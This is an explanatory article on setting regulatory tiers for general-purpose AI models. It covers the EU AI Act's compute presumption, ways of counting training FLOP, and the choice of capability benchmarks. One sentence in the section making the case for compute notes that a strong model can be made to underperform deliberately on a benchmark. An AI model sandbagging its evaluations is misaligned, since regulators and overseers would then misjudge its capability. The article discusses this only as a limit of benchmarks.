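# How to set regulatory tiers for general-purpose AI models with several tests instead of one number

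## What a tier threshold does and which ones are in force

A general-purpose AI model is one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The usual examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. Several jurisdictions now place stricter legal duties on the most capable of these models than on the rest. This requires a tier threshold, a line above which the stricter duties apply to a model or its developer.

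The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two tiers for general-purpose AI models. Every provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models in the upper tier, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", must also evaluate the model with standardised protocols, attack it to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, and report serious incidents, according to *Article 55*, as reprinted by activeMind.legal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding document on how the Commission will apply the Act, also lists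 cybersecurity among these duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

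### Why the line has to work before any harm occurs

Much of the AI Act regulates software by its use. A system that scores loan applicants, for example, counts as high-risk because of what a bank does with it. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* likens it to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers can fit into civilian or military machines. Such a model may be dangerous before anyone knows how it will be used. The upper-tier duties consist largely of testing, risk reduction and security work, which are most useful during development, so a regulator who waited for an accident before assigning models to the tier would impose those duties too late.

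At that early stage, however, nobody can fully observe a model's capability. *Recital 111*, part of the EU legislators' statement of reasons at the front of the Act, acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. Legislators have therefore relied on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one addition or multiplication. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures capability more directly and lets evaluators compare models' results.

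Any threshold can leave out a model that belongs in the tier (a missed model) or include one that does not (a needless capture). Suppose one model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in training and performs poorly, while another used 8 × 10^24 and performs as well as anything on the market. No compute threshold classifies both correctly, because any threshold low enough to include the good model also includes the poor one. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both errors takes more information about the models, which is the basic argument for using a battery. A battery is a set of tests, each with a written procedure and a cut-off, whose results a fixed rule combines into one decision. It is harder to determine whether the extra information is worth the work of collecting it.

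### The EU rule, step by step

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, sets out two routes into the upper tier. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Evaluators must establish this using appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate an individual model, which means deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel.

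Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This places the model in the tier automatically unless its provider shows that it does not belong there. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to demonstrate each model's capabilities.

The European Commission's guidelines treat "the most advanced models" as a changing group, so the capability needed to count as high-impact should rise over time, but the number is fixed. To keep the number in line with the definition of high-impact, Article 51(3) directs the Commission to adopt delegated acts, "when necessary", that amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission writes itself. It enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects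 within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because companies allocate computing resources well before training begins, the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider reports it to two significant digits (for example, 2.3 × 10^25) and describes the method. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

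Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The guidelines fill in how the Commission will treat such a rebuttal:

- The provider carries the burden of proof and has to submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. Forecast results count if training is not finished.
- The Commission looks at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and at anything else that bears on capability.
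- Safety measures are no ground for exclusion. A dangerous model with good safeguards stays in the tier, and the provider can use the safeguards to meet its duties there.
- The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the model leaves the tier when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of the models in the tier is public, while protecting trade secrets.

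This scheme has a gap at the notification stage. Suppose a model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP matches the best models in the world. Under the wording of Article 51(1)(a), it belongs in the upper tier. But as the Commission reads the Act, until a delegated act adds other criteria, the duty to notify arises only from the compute threshold or from certain modifications of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider would not have to notify the Commission because of its model's benchmark results. The EU therefore relies mostly on the Commission to notice such models and designate them.

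### Seven criteria and very few numbers

The Commission must consider the seven criteria of Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. The table follows the wording in *Annex XIII*, a copy of the text from the compliance firm Prighter.

| Point | Criterion | Figure in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) | None |
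| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or an indication of it from the cost, time or energy of training | None |
| (d) | Input and output modalities, such as text to text or text to image; state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality; special types of input and output, such as biological sequences | None |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the number of tasks without additional training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | None |
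| (f) | High impact on the internal market because of the model's reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | None |

So the Act already contains most of the elements of a battery of tests: size, data, compute, capability and reach. It lacks cut-offs and a rule for combining the results. Point (d) refers to thresholds for each modality but gives none. The one figure in the annex is 10,000 business users. A model available to that many is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but this is one consideration among seven, and the Commission still has to decide before the model enters the tier. The figure of 10^25 in Article 51(2) takes effect without any decision.

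The annex also assigns no weights to its criteria. The European Commission has stated in its official FAQ that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Without fixed weights, the Commission can respond to a kind of model that nobody anticipated in 2024. But a provider below the compute threshold cannot work out in advance whether its model is at risk of designation, and two careful officials could reach different answers from the same file.

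In recital 111, the legislators described compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Any new thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and could take account of how many users the model may affect. This is close to a specification for a rule with several tests, which the Commission has the legal power to write without reopening the Act.

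### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

The EU uses a second compute figure to distinguish general-purpose models, which are subject to the basic duties, from other AI models. The Act defines a general-purpose model only in words. Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

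The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the higher level, with another 126 possibly above it.

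This lower threshold already combines two tests, compute and modality, and a model must pass both. A chess program trained on 10^24 FLOP has ten times the necessary compute but generates neither language nor images, so it does not qualify. The Commission also allowed exceptions for models that the two tests misclassify. A system that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it exceeds the compute threshold and produces text, because it can do only one thing. An unusually versatile model trained with little compute can still be included. The Commission relied on judgement for these exceptions because it considered a precise list of the necessary capabilities unfeasible, but in a footnote it left open the use of benchmarks later.

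### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but this changed very little for these thresholds. The regulation's numbered changes go from Article 50 straight to Article 56, so Articles 51 and 52 stand as before. It restates the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Articles 51(3) and 52(4), the second of which covers changes to Annex XIII. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Mondaq notes that the amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, neither suspend nor defer the duties for general-purpose models.

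The Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines either. The Danish version of the download page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (European Commission, 2025), gives only the publication date, 18 July 2025, and lists no newer edition.

The consolidated text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still has the figure of 10^25, so no delegated act had changed the threshold by then. An act that only added benchmarks might be a separate instrument that leaves this text unchanged, so its absence is harder to prove, but the news reports give no hint of one. In July 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans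 that September. By February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but had moved "systemic-risk criteria" to the less urgent items, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months.

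The Commission has also not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026. Without one, a regulator who wanted to add a benchmark to the threshold now would have to write the testing procedure as well.

### Lines in the United States and South Korea

Legislators outside the EU have mostly chosen a compute threshold ten times the EU's, and the American states add a test of the developer's size.

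| Law | Compute line for the model | Revenue line for the developer | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below the line |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (applies from 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | None |
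| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | None for this tier | The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of wide and serious effects |

California uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The compute threshold defines a "frontier model", and anyone who trains one has some disclosure and incident-reporting duties. Those whose revenue is also above the threshold are "large frontier developers", who must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A young company with a very capable model but little revenue therefore avoids the heaviest duties, which makes sense as a way to limit compliance costs but much less sense as a way to address the risks of the model itself. New York legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a threshold based on a developer's spending on compute, then replaced it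 with a revenue threshold when they amended the law. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Because New York's threshold changed after the bill first passed, Illinois's thresholds are best taken from the final text of the law rather than from summaries of earlier drafts.

A model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be in the upper tier in the EU and below the threshold everywhere else in the table. The American thresholds are definitions, not presumptions, so a developer above them cannot rebut the classification by showing that its model performs poorly. Outside the EU, South Korea comes closest to a combined test because compute alone does not suffice there, but its other conditions have no numerical thresholds. None of these laws sets a cut-off for a benchmark score.

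### The expert studies for the Commission

The most detailed proposals for filling that gap are in six external studies published in October 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The centre coordinated the pool of experts behind them from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies the Act to general-purpose models. *Training Compute Thresholds* deals with the existing proxy, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* with the lower boundary, and *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* with the capability test in Article 51(1)(a). Two others consider safety benchmarks and reach as possible criteria, and the last covers when a modified model's behaviour has changed enough that it should count as a new model. The work informed the guidelines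 of July 2025, but the studies express their authors' opinions, and the Commission has not adopted them as its position.

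## Training compute as the first test: how it is counted and where it misleads

A compute threshold works only if two people who count the same training run arrive at roughly the same number, and no standard method for counting exists yet. Developers and researchers use two methods, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre study, sets out both for the AI Act.

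### Counting from the chips and from the model

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% in language-model training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another's results. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that one NVIDIA A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 such chips at full speed, or about 130,000 at 40% utilisation.

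The other method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Training then calculates how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. This formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

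Here is the simple formula for three models whose developers (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) have published the inputs:

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% |

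DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts. A regulator who calculated training compute using all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times the correct figure, and would place the model well above the threshold instead of well below it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticised the laws for not specifying how to count compute for such models, and recommended counting the operations of every expert. Counting active parameters already does so when a developer trains the experts together, because each token adds the operations of the experts that processed it.

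The hardware method provides a check on Llama's compute figure. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take. The same run would have taken 134 days at 20% utilisation and 45 days at 60%, so an outsider guessing the utilisation can be wrong by a factor of three.

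For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The hardware method counts all computation on the developer's own chips but cannot distinguish between training techniques. The model method can distinguish between them and works before training starts, but it requires design and data details that developers often keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation but want providers to report both estimates so the regulator can average them.

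Their study recommends the geometric mean in its main text and the harmonic mean in its annex. A legal text would have to name one of them, because the choice can decide whether a model is above the EU threshold. Suppose the two estimates are 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, a factor of two apart, which is about the largest gap that earlier comparisons found. The geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, which is below it.

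### What belongs in the total

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes all computation used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more (14% in the highest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model). They also argued that it would be a burden to recount compute after every round of fine-tuning, which is often done by a different company.

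That argument soon became outdated. About 20% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, came after pre-training. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, admit that they would not have anticipated this a year earlier. They start from the opposite default, counting all compute unless a provider can exclude it. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

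| Technique | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) | Training on the text | Writing the text, and training the model that wrote it |
| Distillation (a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's outputs) | Training the student, and running the teacher to guide it | Training the teacher, if it stays fixed |
| Reinforcement learning (a model learns from scores on its own attempts) | Producing the attempts and learning from them | Training a fixed scoring model |
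| Merging (averaging the parameters of several models) | The shared base once, plus the extra training of each branch | Repeat counts of the shared base |
| Mixture of experts built from existing models | The constituent with the most compute | The other constituents |
| Failed experiments | Nothing | All of it |

The rule for merging counts a shared base model only once. If the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and two branches trained from it took another 10^24 each, the merged model's total is 10^25 FLOP. Counting the base separately for each branch would give 1.8 × 10^25.

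In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts a model learns from can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the total.

Synthetic data is the weakest part of the scheme. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate it because a developer can reuse the data for other models, and because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. Developers also discard many of the samples they generate, so the same training example can take very different amounts of compute depending on whether it was the best of ten answers or the best of a hundred. These are good practical reasons, but they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation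 among the things to count. The exclusion also gives developers an odd incentive to have a teacher model write ordinary text for a student model to read, because running the teacher counts if the student learns from its probabilities for each next token but not if the student learns from its text.

The rule for mixtures built from existing models has a similar weakness. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP when combined, not 10^26. The study acknowledges that a developer could hide compute this way, though it found no sign that anyone does.

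To limit paperwork, providers could also skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because the two estimation methods disagree by about that much even after averaging. The allowance does little harm to the compute count, but it could leave out the stage that matters most for capability. The stage that gave DeepSeek-R1 its reasoning ability, for example, used roughly 20% of the model's compute.

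### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws". Lower loss tends to bring better capabilities. Better capabilities tend to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more things and will rely on it more. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They support using it mainly because it is practical.

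A developer can estimate compute before training begins and knows it before release. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can be reasonably certain of the amount a few days to two weeks before pre-training. Capability tests are impossible at that stage because the model does not exist yet.

Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company that rents out chips can tell how much computation the chips did without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but a developer can deliberately make a strong model do badly on a benchmark.

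Finally, training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates assume optimistic rental prices and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in that range spares most start-ups and universities, at least for a while. The compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

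All this supports using compute as an initial filter, followed by closer examination. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise considers compute most useful as an initial metric. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would make compute the primary threshold, because evaluations cannot detect dangers that nobody thought to test for. That is a fair point, but a compute figure does not reveal those dangers either and only gives regulators a reason to examine the largest models more carefully.

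*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a company may go ahead with a risky activity, because it is an even less direct measure of risk than capabilities are. Heim and Koessler think the EU rule mostly respects this limit, since a provider can rebut the presumption. But if a provider does not contest it, compute is the only test applied.

### Better algorithms

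Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods, so a fixed number of FLOP corresponds to more capability each year. The rate is uncertain. Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated a halving every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The last column below applies each rate for two years, about the time since the AI Act entered into force.

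| Estimate | Compute halves every | Yearly gain | Compute that would match a 10^25 model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 16 months | 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Language models, slow end | 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Language models, central | 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Language models, fast end | 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The slow and fast ends of the language-model estimate differ by a factor of eight after two years. Better measurements will be hard to get because, as Erben and colleagues point out, testing a training method at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. They add that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, so even a correct average could mislead in a particular year.

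Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are natural progress, not evasion, and that they weaken the proxy gradually. Developers have also tended to spend the savings on larger models. Between 2018 and 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, faster than the central estimate of algorithmic gains. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, since they get more capability from the same compute. But the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day, and as those move further above 10^25, there is also a reason to raise it. Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what the regulator wants it to capture.

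### Work after pre-training and at the time of use

Developers can greatly improve a model without another large training run. They can have it write out its reasoning, produce several answers and choose the best, or look up documents. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques, and others applied after pre-training, improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Most of the extra computation happens while people use the model, so it isn't counted in the training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility study, lists the same gap, along with distillation and fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute.

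Erben and colleagues answer that downstream companies apply these techniques, so the techniques fall outside a threshold for developers. That answer works for a customer who writes clever prompts, but much less well when the developer trains a model to reason at length and sells it in that form. Their method counts any such reasoning the model generates during training, but not the reasoning it later generates for each user.

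The clearest example of how training compute can mislead is OpenAI's GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4.5 in 2025. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch AI found that it had probably taken less compute to train. OpenAI appears to have put more of its effort into post-training. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

This weakens Transformer's claim that the best language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. It is consistent with Heim and Koessler's narrower prediction that work after pre-training would not lift a model past others with orders of magnitude more compute. Large differences in compute may therefore still indicate which model is more capable, even if small ones do not. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP is very unlikely to match the best trained with 10^26, but one trained with 8 × 10^24 may well match one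 trained with 2 × 10^25.

### Single skills

Scaling laws predict loss, which is not what regulators care about. Erben and colleagues find that compute is somewhat useful for predicting a model's average performance across many tasks, but much less so for any one task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% correctly. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute, and brought a 125-million-parameter model to 63%. However, these small models had learned one kind of problem and lacked the flexibility of larger models across subjects.

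Hooker reaches a similar conclusion from the research on scaling. Programming ability has improved fairly predictably with compute, but many other skills have improved erratically, and researchers often fit their scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. She also examines the separate threshold of 10^23 operations that a 2023 US executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not look clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training total.

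How well training compute works as a test depends on what the test is for. High-impact capabilities in the AI Act concern general ability, so the test should predict average performance across many tasks. Compute is a much worse guide to whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker wrote her essay as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. She concludes that current compute thresholds are short-sighted and will probably not reduce risk. Besides the problems above, she objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She also objects that the thresholds don't account for safety training, so two models with equal compute receive equal treatment even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, she notes that a single threshold penalises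 models that serve many languages, since each additional language takes more compute.

Her most striking evidence is the improvement in small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of its parameters. This shows that parameter count is a poor guide to performance, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 160 billion if it trains on twenty times as much text. The smaller models in such comparisons therefore do surprisingly well partly because they trained on more data, which a compute count would include.

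Heim and Koessler accept several of Hooker's points but think that she misjudges the job of a threshold, which is to select models for scrutiny. Erben and colleagues respond to her objections one at a time:

- **Small models that outperform large ones.** The Commission can designate them individually, so the threshold need not catch them.
- **The arbitrary number.** They agree that regulators should explain it, and propose to choose it so that it captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models.
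- **Unclear measurement.** Hardware-based estimates avoid most of the difficulties, and standard rules can settle the rest.
- **A number that goes out of date.** An expert body should review it continuously.

The reply about measurement is the most convincing because their proposal contains actual rules, though the ones for synthetic data are disputable. Designation is a weaker answer because the notification gap leaves the Commission to find such models itself. The reply about updating depends on the regulator acting, and the 10^25 figure had not changed by July 2026.

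Hooker would keep compute as one component of a risk index with several measures, define it more precisely and adjust the threshold as the field changes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also offers complementary measures as an option. The two camps agree more than the tone of the debate suggests, since Heim and Koessler also recommend capability tests after the compute filter. They mainly disagree about whether compute alone should determine which models are tested.

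### What compute can decide

The evidence supports using compute as an initial filter that takes little effort and exempts clearly weaker models from the more demanding tests. It can be applied before any other test, and it separates models well when their compute differs by a factor of a hundred. It is unreliable close to the threshold, where the choice of average, the treatment of synthetic data or a year of algorithmic progress can outweigh the difference between two models.

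A gate therefore has to sit well below the level at which regulators expect models to belong in the upper tier, because a strong model that falls below the gate gets no further tests. Of the three models in the first table, only Llama 3.1 405B would go on to further tests with a gate at 10^25. Lowering the gate to 10^24 would add DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and their measured capabilities could then determine their tier. A lower gate would also mean more models to test.

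## Choosing the other tests: data, capability, safety and reach

Any test added to the compute threshold should correct one of its errors, either by identifying strong models that took little compute or by exempting weak ones that took a lot. It also has to produce a result in time, at a price providers can afford. The candidates in Annex XIII and in the expert studies for the Commission differ widely on these points, and some largely duplicate the compute figure.

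### Data

The EU AI Act already uses data to describe general-purpose models. Recital 98, which the Joint Research Centre quotes in its categorisation study, treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". Neither the recital nor Annex XIII specifies how much data counts as large.

A developer knows the number of training tokens before training starts and can report it with almost no effort. But the usual formula for training compute already multiplies tokens by parameters, so a separate token count adds little. A token is also not a fixed unit, because each developer's software splits text in its own way.

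The bigger difficulty is that equal amounts of data can produce very different models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran four benchmarks on 33 models. Their results include the three models whose compute the previous section calculated:

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | Score on GPQA-diamond (hard science questions) | Score on MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) |
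|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 55% | 66% |

The token counts are within about 20% of each other, yet the scores differ by up to 21 points, and the model with the least compute did best. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this trial a proof of concept with known failures, so no single figure deserves much weight. The models also differ in design and later training as well as in data. Still, the table fits the paper's general point that capability can depend greatly on data quality, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

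Data quality has no agreed measure. Token counts don't measure it, because a developer could collect 30 trillion tokens of web text, discard the worst two thirds and get a better model. To prove that the filter worked, the developer would have to train models on both the filtered and unfiltered text and compare their benchmark results. A regulator might as well look at the benchmark results of the finished model. Quality also depends on the purpose, since excellent data for programming may be useless for medicine.

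The kind of training data is more useful to a regulator than the amount. If a developer trained a model on images and sound, text benchmarks alone will miss part of what the model can do. If the training data contain many protein or DNA sequences, the model may need biological tests even if its general benchmark results are ordinary. Regulators can miss fewer models by using the kind of data as a flag for extra testing.

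The flag should not place a model in the upper tier by itself, because a model such as xTrimoPGLM can exceed a biological threshold without looking clearly more dangerous. The flag should also depend on the absolute amount of biological data, not its share of the training set. For example, 400 billion tokens of biological sequences make up 40% of a training set of one trillion tokens but under 3% of a set of 15 trillion, even though the amount of biological data is the same. In the EU, this flag would matter mainly for language models with a large biological component, since a model that produces only sequences fails the Commission's modality test.

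### Capability benchmarks

Benchmarks come closest to measuring the criterion in Article 51(1)(a), which is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. They can reduce both errors by revealing strong models below the compute threshold and weak ones above it. Their main drawback is that, before training, a provider can only forecast the results.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest choosing benchmarks that meet five conditions:

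- Researchers and developers generally accept the benchmark. Signs of this include more than 100 citations and regular use in developers' own comparisons of leading models.
- It measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the other benchmarks in the set lack.
- It is not saturated. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling.
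- It is public, so that providers can download every question in a convenient format and run the test themselves. The regulator could keep hidden test sets as a check.
- It costs no more than about $1,000 to run on a model of similar quality, and takes one skilled person no more than three working days to set up and run. If a benchmark is too expensive, the regulator can specify a subset of its questions.

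They admit that the signs of acceptance are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, and would leave the final choice to whichever body selects the benchmarks. They also suggest that a multi-disciplinary group of experts advise on the choice and create new benchmarks where needed.

The cost limits are modest for a developer near the EU threshold. Six benchmarks at the limit would take $6,000 and 18 working days, while renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. The tests would be a heavier burden on the many developers of small models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues run the cheapest ones first and stop if a model does poorly.

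They propose six benchmarks. The table gives their assessments from 2025, with the best score on each of the four benchmarks that they ran.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Citations in July 2025 | Best score in the trial | Assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with ten answer options per question | 516 | 81% | Possibly almost saturated, though probably not with simple prompts |
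| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 823 | 72% | Clearly not saturated |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 2,411 | 95% | Apparently not saturated |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 5,561 | 97% | Plausibly saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | Not given | Not run | Use 50 of the 500 tasks to save money |
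| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | Not given | Not run | Use the smaller "lite" version |

These assessments are too old to use in October 2026. The authors recommend a review every six months, and two would have fallen due since July 2025. MATH-level-5 and HumanEval had only five and three points of room left at the top even then, so a regulator should expect neither to separate today's best models. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond had more room, but they too need new measurements before anyone relies on them. The two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, had no results in the trial at all. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

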